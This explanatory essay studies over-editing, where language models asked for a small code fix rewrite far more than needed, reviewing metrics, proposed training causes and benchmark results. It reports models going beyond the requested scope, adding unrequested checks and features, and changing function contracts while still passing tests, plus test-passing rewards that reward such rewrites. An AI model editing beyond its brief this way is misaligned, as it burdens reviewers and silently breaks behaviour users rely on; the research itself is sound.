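# Why language models rewrite more code than an edit request requires

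## What over-editing is and which causes have been proposed

Over-editing occurs when a language model, asked for a small correction to existing code, returns a program that works but differs from the original in many more places than the correction needed. Somebody has to read every changed line before accepting it, which takes time, and a large rewrite can alter behaviour that no test checks.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives a clear case involving a short Python function from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. The function contains an off-by-one error, meaning that a boundary is one place away from where it should be. Changing one line fixes it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines check the inputs, convert them to a fixed numeric type, mask missing values and resample a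 curve. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version both pass all five of the task's tests, so none of the added code was needed to pass them.

Fixing the bug does not seem to require a large rewrite. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 leading models, and among those whose five attempts all passed the tests, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Some models made a nearly minimal patch, while others rewrote the function. The most recent releases did not always make smaller edits than the models they replaced.

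### What the term covers

The term "over-editing" applies only to answers that work, since a rewrite that fails the tests is a wrong answer whatever its size. In practice, an answer counts as working if it passes the available tests, which is a somewhat weaker standard than being correct. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, took 216 model repairs that had passed a benchmark's own tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming-practice site with a fuller set of hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four. On average, the share of changed lines that had been necessary was 0.25 in the rejected repairs and 0.45 in the accepted ones. Four cases are weak evidence, but the difference is in the direction a wary reviewer would expect.

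The term "over-editing" also excludes broad changes that the programmer requested. Someone who asks for a refactoring (a reorganisation of code that doesn't change its behaviour) or a new feature wants wide edits, so Zhu and colleagues leave such requests out of their study.

Added tests and documentation are harder to classify as over-editing. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied coding agents, which are language models running in software that lets them read and edit files and run commands. They count new tests and documentation separately from code. They separate tests because the grading procedure resets the test files, so an added test cannot change the result and the grading cannot show whether anyone needed it. They also note that a reviewer may welcome many of these tests. Tests alone make up 61% of the extra edits they found on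 SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks drawn from real Python projects, so a patch can be much longer than a human developer's and still contain little surplus code.

In the extreme case, a model is asked to debug a program that has no bug, so any edit is unnecessary. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls making such edits "hallucinating bugs" and measures it separately from over-editing on broken code.

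### Three measures

Judging an edit too large requires a standard for how large it needed to be. Researchers have used several standards, and three recur in the evidence on causes.

Excess edit distance is the measure that Zhu and colleagues use. They plant the bugs themselves, so they know the minimal fix exactly: it is the reversal of what they did. Write C for the buggy code, G for the code after the minimal fix, and M for the model's output. The distance d between two versions starts from the smallest number of tokens (names, operators, brackets and so on) that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. Dividing that number by the token count of the longer version keeps the result between 0 and 1. Then

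excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the buggy function has 100 tokens and the minimal fix replaces one. The distance d(G, C) is then 1/100, or 0.01. The model inserts 60 tokens and replaces 15, returning a function of 160 tokens. That is 75 token edits, so d(M, C) is 75/160, or 0.47, and the excess is 0.46. A model that replaced only the faulty token would score zero, and the score can fall slightly below zero when a model finds a repair smaller than the reversal. Zhu and colleagues remove comments before comparing, so extra comments don't raise the score.

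Excess edit distance agrees well with programmers' judgments. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had produced them. When a majority preferred one repair, it had the lower excess edit distance 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% of the time for faithfulness to the original. The measure is less reliable for judging a single repair. In an audit of 100 working repairs with high scores, the annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 and a legitimate alternative fix in 17, and could not decide about the other four.

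Edit precision, which Chai and colleagues introduced, works in lines and asks how many of them the repair needed:

edit precision = edited lines that a fix needed ÷ all lines the model edited

To calculate the numerator, the researchers build a test version of the program for each planted bug, with the model's own edit for that bug and the reference fix for every other bug. If that version passes, they search the model's edit for the shortest continuous stretch of lines that still passes. They credit the model with those lines, up to the length of the reference fix plus a small tolerance.

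Suppose a program has two one-line bugs, and a model fixes both by editing ten lines. One fix needs only one of those lines, and the other, as the model wrote it, needs three. Chai and colleagues allow a tolerance of two extra lines for a one-line bug, so each fix can get credit for at most three lines. The model therefore gets credit for 1 + 3 = 4 lines, and its edit precision is 4/10, or 0.4.

A failed repair gets no credit under this scheme. Low edit precision can therefore mean either unnecessary edits or a failed fix, so it needs to be read alongside the pass rate. Excess edit distance avoids this ambiguity because Zhu and colleagues normally compute it only over passing repairs, but it then leaves out the tasks a model failed. Edit precision tracks human judgement fairly well. It has a rank correlation of 0.72 with experienced Python programmers' ratings of how targeted a patch was.

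Both measures depend on a reference fix. In a real repository there may be many acceptable fixes, and the one a developer happened to write need not be the smallest. Goel and colleagues get round this by taking the finished patch apart. They split it into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undo one block at a time and rerun the task's tests. A block counts as needed if undoing it makes a test fail. Then

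necessity precision = needed blocks ÷ all blocks

Their own illustration is a function named parse_date, which raises an error on an empty string when it should return None (Python's value for "nothing"). An imagined agent submits a patch of four blocks:

- a check on the type of the input
- a line that writes a debugging message to a log
- the fix itself
- a new name for a local variable

Undoing the fix makes the task's test fail. Undoing any one of the other three edits doesn't affect any test result, so the necessity precision is 1/4.

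The result depends on the tests. If the project also had a test that passed a number to parse_date, the type check in the same patch might well count as needed. On SWE-bench Verified, the task tests mark a third of the code blocks in human developers' patches as unneeded. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the unneeded share as an upper bound on true excess, and they grade developers' patches the same way for comparison. Undoing blocks one at a time is also a weakness, because if two blocks do the same job, each looks unneeded while the other stays in place.

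### How developers train a coding model

Developers train a coding model in stages, and the proposed causes of over-editing point to different ones.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, using a very large body of text and code. The resulting model is good at continuing a document but does not reliably do what a user asks.

In instruction tuning, developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to produce those answers. For code, a request might contain a broken function and the answer a corrected one. The answer often uses whole-file generation, in which the model writes out the complete file or function, including the parts that should stay the same.

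In preference training, the model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the best one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen one and less likely to produce answers like those rejected. Qualities that raters reward therefore become more common in the model's output, whether or not the developers intended them.

Reinforcement learning on tests replaces the rater with a computer. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the computer runs each one, and the score steers further training. In the simplest version, which Zhan and colleagues describe as the common recipe for code models, the score is

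reward = 1 if the new program passes every test, and 0 if it does not

This formula does not include the original program, so in a repair task the reward does not measure how much of that program the model keeps.

Actual training runs don't follow this sequence exactly, because developers repeat and mix stages. Companies publish little about how they trained their commercial models, so nobody outside OpenAI can look up which stage led GPT-5.4 to write the 60 extra lines. Outsiders have to infer the causes from experiments on models they can train themselves and from the behaviour of commercial models.

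### The proposed causes and what they predict

One explanation is that models are trained much more on whole files and functions than on the small changes programmers made to produce them, so they write whole files and functions. In the blog post *Free Idea*, veteran programmer Kent Beck argues that models trained on snapshots of large codebases bring those codebases' heavy design patterns into small projects that don't need them.

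Another proposed cause is raters' preferences. If people comparing two answers tend to pick the one with visible improvements, such as extra checks or tidier names, preference training will teach a model to make such changes whether or not the request called for them.

The last proposed cause is the test-passing reward, which gives the same score to a one-line fix and a complete rewrite if both pass. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that training for correctness alone ignores how much of the original program the model modifies. Zhan and colleagues ask whether the reward is "a root cause of over-editing".

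These explanations differ in how much evidence supports them. For the reward explanation, Ke and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues each trained models on a test-passing reward and measured the size of the edits throughout training. Beck has never trained a large model and calls the remedy in the post, training on changes as well as code, "complete speculation". The rater explanation is the least developed in print. Zhu and colleagues come close when they write that a model's default policy looks more like "produce a robust solution" than a search for the smallest patch, but they do not attribute that policy to anyone's preferences.

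Each explanation does make predictions that an experiment could contradict:

| Proposed cause | Stage at which over-editing should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data built around whole files and functions | Pretraining and instruction tuning, before any preference training or test-passing reward | Training on changes as well as finished code; output formats in which the model writes only the changed lines |
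| Raters who prefer visible improvement | Preference training, with smaller edits from the same model just before it | Comparisons in which the smaller of two working edits wins |
| Rewards that check only whether tests pass | Reinforcement learning on tests, with edits growing as training proceeds | A reward that also depends on how much the model changed, or on how much of the change was needed |

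The column on stages is the more informative of the two, because a remedy can work without addressing the cause. A penalty on large edits, for example, should shrink them whatever made them large. In the simplest remedy, Zhu and colleagues used the prompt to ask the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, and average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131 without any training. All three explanations are consistent with that result.

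Evidence about which training stage causes over-editing is limited. A model fresh from pretraining does not follow edit requests well enough for a fair test, and many of the open models that researchers start from have already been through several stages. The causes may also combine. Training data could give a model a tendency to rewrite, which a reward for passing tests then strengthens. An experiment in which edits grow under that reward would therefore not show that they were minimal beforehand.

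## Arguments from how the models are trained

A proposed cause can be rejected without an experiment if the training process it describes would not make edits larger, because large edits are then no evidence for it. All three mechanisms could make edits larger in theory, but each depends on an extra assumption that can only be tested with data.

### Writing out whole files

An early version of the whole-file argument comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor built around language models. Its May 2024 blog post, *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second*, explains why the editor had models rewrite an entire file instead of writing a diff, which lists only the lines to remove and add. Most of the models Cursor tried wrote inaccurate diffs. One reason the post suggests is that models have "likely seen more full-files of code than diffs of code", especially in the stages after pretraining.

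Cursor was explaining why models write bad diffs, rather than why they make large edits. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2025) comes closer to a general claim. It notes that engineers mainly write code by editing existing programs, while language models write a program in a single pass, and suggests that the scarcity of edit data may be why. The paper's starting dataset is one example of instruction-tuning data. It combines the Python parts of two public datasets and contains more than 88,900 pairs of an instruction and a program, generated by other language models. Neither Cursor nor the paper compares the number of whole files with the number of diffs in training data, so the size of the imbalance is a guess, though a reasonable one.

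Getting from there to over-editing takes another step, which concerns copying. In whole-file generation, there is some chance at every unchanged token that the model writes something else. Suppose it copies each token correctly with probability r, and that slips are independent of one another. Then

chance of copying n tokens exactly = rⁿ

With r = 0.999 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would copy a 1,000-token file exactly in only 37% of attempts. The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

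| Reliability per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Random slips don't explain over-editing, although the arithmetic is sound. They would be scattered through the file, and many would break the program, which would make them failed repairs rather than over-edits. They would also be too rare to add 60 new lines of input checks, since a model with 99.9% reliability makes one slip per 1,000 tokens on average.

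Models over-edit in systematic ways. Zhu and colleagues sorted large working repairs by type and found that added checks and rewritten data flow were the most common. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two language models to label agents' oversized patches, and the most frequent labels were verbose code and changes beyond the scope of the task. Cursor had already noticed that GPT-4 deleted commented-out code and tended to "fix/clean up" unrelated parts of the file.

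Dropping the assumption that slips are random repairs the whole-file argument. A model's prediction for the next token depends both on the file in the prompt and on what usually comes next in similar code. These conflict on unusual lines, where the model may write the more common code instead. In an invented example, a 1,000-token file has 990 ordinary tokens, each copied with 99.99% reliability, and ten unusual ones, each copied with 80% reliability. The model would reproduce the file exactly about 10% of the time and make 2.1 changes on average, two of them to the unusual tokens. One change can also lead to others. If the model renames a variable where it first appears, it will probably use the new name further down, so the code still runs.

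Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, has described this kind of tendency towards typical code. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, excerpted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he recalls writing a custom routine to synchronise a training run across eight graphics processors. The models kept trying to bring back the standard component it replaced, which he attributed to their having "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things".

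This version predicts changes towards typical code, so it explains added checks only if typical code has more checks than the file the model is editing. There is some reason to doubt that public code has that many checks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, cites a comparison in which code by AI agents was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents were repeatedly extending their own programs, which makes code wordier, so the figure overstates the gap for a single edit. Still, imitating public code should not make a model much wordier than public code. Instruction tuning is a better candidate, because other models may have written the example answers, and a model trained on those answers also learns the habits of the models that wrote them.

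### Raters who favour visible improvement

The rater argument started in research on ordinary text and is usually made about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training. Kadam cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that longer responses accounted for much of the improvement in reward during RLHF. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a study of coding agents that keep modifying code that is already sound, borrows from research on text the explanation that RLHF rewards responses raters approve of, which are not always correct. According to Kadam, though, nobody had directly studied the length effect on code quality.

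The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a reward, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The function on the right is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, and a large advantage gives a probability close to 100%. Suppose two repairs both work, but one changes a single line while the other also adds an input check and tidier names. If these visible additions raise its reward by 0.4, raters choose the larger repair with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. They would still choose the one-line fix in about four comparisons out of ten, so their preference for the larger repair would be hard to notice from a handful of votes.

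Training can turn that mild lean into a strong habit. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' choices. From a 60/40 split it recovers the gap of about 0.4. Reinforcement learning then looks for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, and that is to write the larger repair every time, not 60% of the time. The main restraint is a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. Write β for the strength of the penalty. At the optimum of the usual objective,

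odds of a large repair after training = odds before × e^(0.4/β)

Suppose the model initially writes the larger repair 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and the raters' preference stays the same. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the share rises only to 27%. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), the odds are multiplied by 55 and the share reaches 93%.

*Elongation*, a short online explainer, makes the equivalent argument about the length of text answers, saying that raters scored longer ones higher "a little more often". RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture that accompanies an online textbook, describes what developers see when this goes too far. The training reward keeps rising, while the model's results on other measures peak and then decline. One symptom is verbose, confident answers that score well without helping more.

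All of this depends on the sign of the bonus. If raters prefer the smaller repair by the same margin, the gap is −0.4, and with β = 0.1 the same training cuts the share of large repairs from 20% to about 0.5%. This is a serious possibility, since *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) assumes in its experiments that people prefer simple, concise code, the opposite of what the rater argument requires.

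Findings about text length can't establish whether raters favour larger edits, because a long answer can contain a small edit. If a model returns a 100-line function with one line corrected, the answer is long but the edit is tiny. If it instead rewrites the function in 50 lines, the answer is half as long but the edit is much larger, so a rater who simply likes length would pick the minimal fix. How developers present the comparison probably matters too. A rater who sees two finished functions can easily spot an extra check but may not notice how much of the original has gone, whereas a diff shows every changed line. Researchers therefore need to test whether raters favour larger edits, because it doesn't follow from the Bradley-Terry model.

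### Rewards for passing tests

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* notes that a reward for passing tests treats a complete rewrite and a targeted fix alike. This does not by itself mean that training on the reward makes edits larger, because ignoring edit size is different from favouring large edits. A model with only two options is enough to show the difference.

Let the model answer a repair request with either a small edit or a broad one. It chooses the broad edit with probability p. Broad edits pass the tests with probability b and small edits with probability s. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so

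average reward = p × b + (1 − p) × s

Training adjusts an internal number, θ, that sets p through the same logistic function as before. The push on θ is the slope of the average reward:

push towards broad edits = p × (1 − p) × (b − s)

The product p × (1 − p) is positive whenever the model uses both options, so the sign of the difference in pass rates determines the direction of the push. With p = 0.3, b = 0.8 and s = 0.7, the push is 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.021. Swapping the two pass rates makes it −0.021, which is a push towards small edits. If both options pass equally often, whether 80% or 20% of the time, the push is zero.

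Small differences in pass rate compound over a long run. In a simple training scheme where the model learns each round to imitate only its own passing attempts, each round multiplies the odds of a broad edit by b ÷ s. If broad edits start at 30% of attempts and the pass rates stay at b = 0.8 and s = 0.7, their share reaches 62% after ten rounds. With equal pass rates, it stays at 30%, apart from some random drift because each round uses a limited sample of attempts.

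Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, prove a general version for any measurable trait of a model's output. The change in the trait's average level over one training step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplied each output's probability. The average therefore rises if outputs with more of the trait tend to have larger factors, and falls if they tend to have smaller ones. This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Soubki and colleagues first checked the result in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality score, but another trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

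The training used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. Hard bugs may well require larger edits and have lower pass rates, but differences between easy and hard bugs have little effect on whether training favors larger edits. That depends mainly on whether attempts that rewrite more pass more often than other attempts at the same bug. Training also can't reinforce rewriting if no attempt does it, so an earlier stage has to produce at least occasional rewrites before a test-passing reward can make them common.

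Broad edits should pass more often when the model is unsure what is wrong. A small edit works only if the model finds the fault, but a rewrite can work without finding it if the model knows what the function is supposed to do. Suppose a model finds and fixes any single bug 90% of the time and rewrites the whole function correctly 80% of the time. Small edits would then succeed 90% of the time with one bug, 81% (0.9²) with two and 73% (0.9³) with three. The same reward would therefore push this model towards small edits when the function has one or two bugs and towards rewrites when it has more.

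Hidden tests can have a similar effect. An extra check for an empty list might handle a case that the tests include, and this reward does not penalize unneeded checks. Thin test suites also make broad edits more likely to be rewarded, because they can miss what the rewrite broke.

In other settings, broad edits should pass less often. A rewrite of a long file has many chances to damage something, as the copying calculation suggests, and an established project often has tests that will catch the damage. Rewriting code with odd but intended behaviour is also risky, particularly if the request doesn't mention that behaviour. If the bug is obvious, a rewrite adds risk without any benefit.

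The evidence on which situation is typical is mixed. Ke and colleagues saw edits grow during training on correctness alone, both in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. This is probably because broad attempts passed more often in their tasks, and they describe the model as making large modifications to "hit" a correct solution. But when Zhu and colleagues asked leading models to preserve the original code, the edits shrank and the average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. This evidence about b − s is indirect, because the instruction may also have made the models follow the existing code more closely, but it suggests that rewriting gave those models no advantage on short functions.

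The training algorithm itself can favour length even when the reward does not. Kadam cites Liu and colleagues, who identified a bias in GRPO that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. The original algorithm divides the penalty for a failed attempt by the attempt's length, so each token in a 1,000-token failure gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token failure. This is a weak explanation of large edits that work, because among passing attempts the division favours short responses. The division also applies to the whole response, including any reasoning before the code, and Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

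### The claim that models fear exceptions

An exception is an error signal that stops a program unless other code catches it, usually in a try-catch block. On 9 October 2025, Karpathy (2025) wrote on X that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". Many programmers recognised the behaviour. The explanation is a joking conjecture. Karpathy begins the post by admitting to not knowing what the labs do during this training, and ends it with a mock petition for the welfare of language models.

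Later that month, Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) made the claim seriously in *Introducing SWE-1.5*, the company Cognition's announcement of a coding model. They write that rewards based only on checks such as unit tests lead to verbose code with excessive try-catch blocks. Their opinion deserves some weight because they have trained such models, but they give no measurements. They were also presenting a model whose training included grades for code quality, which they offer as part of the remedy.

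Training could favor unnecessary try-catch blocks if they occasionally help code pass a test. An uncaught exception usually fails a test, while a try-catch block around code that never fails changes nothing. Suppose that in one task out of a hundred, the block returns a fallback value that happens to be what the test expects, so that catching exceptions raises the pass rate from 80% to 81%. In the two-option calculation, under the imitation scheme above, a habit found in 30% of answers would reach 60% after 100 rounds. However, some tests check that a function raises an error when it gets bad input, and a model that catches every exception will fail them. If such tests are common enough in the test suites that the labs train on, training would discourage the habit instead.

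The other proposed causes could produce the same habit. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy complained about try-catch blocks again, but this time he gave an explanation from training data. He said that the models "keep trying to make a production code base", soon after blaming their memory of typical code. Raters might also take the extra blocks for a sign of care. A more direct test of the conjecture would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, but with one copy's tests requiring errors to reach the caller. If rewards for passing tests teach models to catch everything, that copy should catch fewer exceptions.

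## Repair tests in which the smallest fix is known

Two large tests of dozens of commercial and open models use planted bugs, so the researchers know the smallest fix. In both tests, models that fix a similar share of the bugs differ widely in how much code they change.

### A test with 400 short functions

Zhu and colleagues inserted bugs into the reference solutions of 400 BigCodeBench tasks, choosing from a fixed list of 14 kinds of small change, such as swapping `<` for `<=`, making a loop run one step too long, replacing `max` with `min`, or reversing a sort order. They put one bug in 232 of the functions and two in the other 168, and they kept a broken function only if it failed the original tests. They chose these mechanical changes over bugs written by a language model so they could control how small each bug was.

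The functions are short, averaging about ten lines of executable code and 110 tokens. Half of the minimal fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

Each model received a task description and the broken function, and returned a corrected function. The test covers 50 settings, each of which is one model with reasoning on or off. Reasoning means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

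Average excess edit distance over the passing repairs ranged from 0.06 to 0.44. For a function of average length and a model that only adds code, an excess of 0.07 corresponds to about 10 inserted tokens, 0.30 to about 50, and 0.44 to about 90. The table shows a selection of models, with reasoning off unless noted. The last two columns show the results when the prompt included a preservation instruction.

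| Model | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Pass rate, with instruction | Excess, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 | 88.5% | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |
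| GPT-5, high reasoning | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

The models that made larger edits did not get more functions right. GPT-5 with high reasoning made the largest edits of all 50 settings and passed 71.3% of the tasks, about 20 percentage points below Opus 4.7. A high pass rate therefore doesn't require edits that large. The comparison can't establish whether rewriting lowered GPT-5's pass rate, because the two models differ in many other ways.

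The differences follow developers quite closely. All eight OpenAI settings had an average excess of about 0.30 or more, and only one of the other 42 did (a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, at 0.304). With reasoning off, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models fell from 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.151 for Sonnet 4 and 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's models did not improve as steadily, with GPT-4.1 at 0.310, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning at 0.397, GPT-5.4 at 0.327 and GPT-5.5 at 0.299.

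Individual repairs vary a lot around these averages. In a larger run, five models each tried to repair 2,000 broken functions. Of the 8,195 repairs that passed, 32% were no larger than the minimal fix, and 6% had an excess of 0.5 or more.

### What one added sentence does

The usual request ended with "Fix and complete my function." For the second condition, Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" and changed nothing else in the prompt. Average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with decreases in all 50 settings, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them. Added cognitive complexity, a score for extra branches and nesting, fell by 26.6%.

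The models that edited most had the most room to improve. GPT-5 with high reasoning cut its excess editing by almost half and its pass rate rose seven points, while Opus 4.7 barely changed.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on chance or on one choice of words. When three models each made eight attempts at 100 of the tasks, the instruction cut excess by between 17% and 31%, and all three passed more often. Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model:

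| Instruction to Qwen3-14B | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

A model that can cut its surplus edits by four-fifths when told to, without passing fewer tests, was already able to make small edits. Over-editing in this test is therefore mostly the model's default behavior when the request doesn't specify the size of the edit.

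The wording of the usual request may make that default look stronger than it is. The word "complete" suggests that the function is unfinished, and the prompt also includes an instruction to check the function's documentation for requirements. A model could reasonably take this to mean it should add whatever the documentation implies. A request such as "fix the bug in this function" might have produced smaller edits from the start, though Zhu and colleagues did not report testing that.

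Nor did the instruction make the models alike. GPT-5.5 with the instruction still had more than twice the excess of Opus 4.7 without it.

### Reasoning and model size

In an earlier blog post, the researchers reported that reasoning models over-edited more than their non-reasoning counterparts in most of the pairs they compared. The paper compares the two versions of a model only on functions that both repaired, and finds instead that the effect differs from model to model. Without the preservation instruction, reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models compared, with Opus 4.7 a narrow exception.

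A change in the models under comparison probably explains much of this reversal. The paper's full results include several model families in successive versions. In three of them, reasoning raised the average excess of the older version and slightly lowered that of the newer one:

| Older version | Excess, reasoning off → on | Newer version | Excess, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 → 0.395 | GPT-5.5 | 0.2993 → 0.2986 |
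| Kimi K2.5 | 0.140 → 0.151 | Kimi K2.6 | 0.152 → 0.149 |
| GLM 5 | 0.097 → 0.099 | GLM 5.1 | 0.109 → 0.100 |

Claude Opus showed the opposite pattern, with reasoning lowering the excess of version 4.6 from 0.079 to 0.060 but raising that of version 4.7 from 0.070 to 0.075. A tally of pairs thus depends on which releases it includes. Of the 20 pairs in the full results that match by name, the reasoning version had the larger average excess in eight. The two versions differed by less than 0.02 in 14 of the 20, so counting which had the larger excess makes small differences look important.

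Some of these pairs are a single trained model at two settings, such as GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning. Comparing them shows how reasoning for longer before an edit changes the edit. Because both settings have had the same training, the comparison can't show the effect of reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train reasoning models.

Model size doesn't explain over-editing either. Zhu and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct series, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models generally fixed more bugs, but their successful repairs did not get steadily smaller. Average excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The figures for the smallest models mean little because those models repaired so few functions.

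### What sets off a large edit, and what it contains

Difficulty finding the bug does not seem to be the main reason models rewrite code, because the hardest bugs in this test did not produce the largest edits. Bugs in slice bounds (the start and end positions that select part of a list) led to the largest average excess of any kind, at 0.353. Yet models repaired 87.4% of them, the highest pass rate among the six kinds of bug that the paper singles out for large or complex edits. Bugs in sort order had a lower pass rate, 70.9%, and a smaller excess, 0.239.

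Zhu and colleagues suggest that ambiguity matters more than difficulty. A wrong index can look like a sign that the whole function handles its inputs carelessly, so the model changes the rest of the input handling as well as the index. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of results and did not vary ambiguity separately.

They also classified the 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 drafted the categories and applied them, without seeing which model had written each repair. A repair could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

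| Category | Share of large edits | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Added broad checks, validation or fallback behaviour |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solved the task again in a different way |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changed the function's outputs or side effects |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Added extras such as plotting or reporting |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Added backup resources or fixed data |

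Contract drift is the most worrying of these for a programmer. In one example, the original function wrote measurements of processor use to a file as separate lines. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but also changed the function to write all the measurements as a single list. The new code passed the tests, but it would have broken any other program that read the file line by line.

A language model's labels need checking, particularly when the model wrote some of the repairs. As a check, five models from different developers labelled a sample of 500 repairs. They agreed well on most categories but only moderately on contract drift. The labels also seem to identify surplus edits rather than edits in general, because 98.3% of the repairs that were no larger than the minimal fix received no labels.

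GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 large edits. The published shares, with and without its repairs, imply that about 81% of its large edits added defensive checks, compared with 53% for the other four models. Those models more often solved the task again in a different way (70%, against about 54% for GPT-5.5). Over-editing may therefore be more than one habit, and the habits may have different causes. Raters who like signs of care could encourage defensive checks, and so could hidden tests with unusual inputs. It is harder to see how tests would reward feature accretion. In one case, DeepSeek V3.2 added a legend, a grid and lines for the mean to a plot, though the repair did not call for them.

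The averages for the models that edited most heavily probably include some valid alternative fixes. Such fixes made up 17.7% of the clear cases in the audit of large edits, though only one person did that audit.

### Harder bugs and a stricter instruction

Current models can easily make precise fixes to mechanical bugs if the prompt is strict enough. In a pilot with these bugs, which Chai and colleagues ran before building *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, leading models scored at least 90% on both pass rate and edit precision. The researchers wanted a test that would distinguish between the models, so they had language models write the bugs instead.

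Chai and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correct solutions from BigCodeBench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and had them add, delete or change one line to introduce a realistic mistake. They kept a changed program only if it failed the tests. They then combined up to four such bugs in one program, at least three lines apart, so that fixing one would not normally affect another. This gave 7,589 broken programs. They removed 1,838 that at least seven of the nine models under test had repaired perfectly, which left 5,751.

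The prompt was much firmer than the preservation instruction in the other test. It told models to fix only the bugs and make minimal edits. It also told them not to write a new solution, reformat correct lines or touch any comments. Even so, edit precision varied widely:

| Model | Edit precision | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 70.3% |
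| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 45.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 76.1% |

Failed repairs also lower edit precision, but they can't explain the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex, which passed about equally often. Filtering doesn't explain it either. On all 7,589 programs, Sonnet 4.5 had a pass rate of 81.9% and an edit precision of 78.1%, while GPT-5.1-Codex had a pass rate of 82.0% and an edit precision of 50.3%.

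Chai and colleagues also measured the share of inserted bugs that each model fixed. GPT-5.1-Codex scored 71.7%, lower than the share of its programs that passed. This is odd because a program should pass only if all its bugs are gone. The model probably rewrote some programs so heavily that the scoring procedure could not match its edits to individual bugs.

When Chai and colleagues removed the minimal-edit instruction for a sample of 500 programs, edit precision fell for every model they tested. Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B fell below 60%, and GPT-5.1-Codex scored below 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had looked as precise as Sonnet 4.5 with the instruction, but it lost 40 percentage points without it, so much of its precision had come from following the instruction. Two models that make equally small edits when asked to can therefore differ considerably in how much they rewrite by default.

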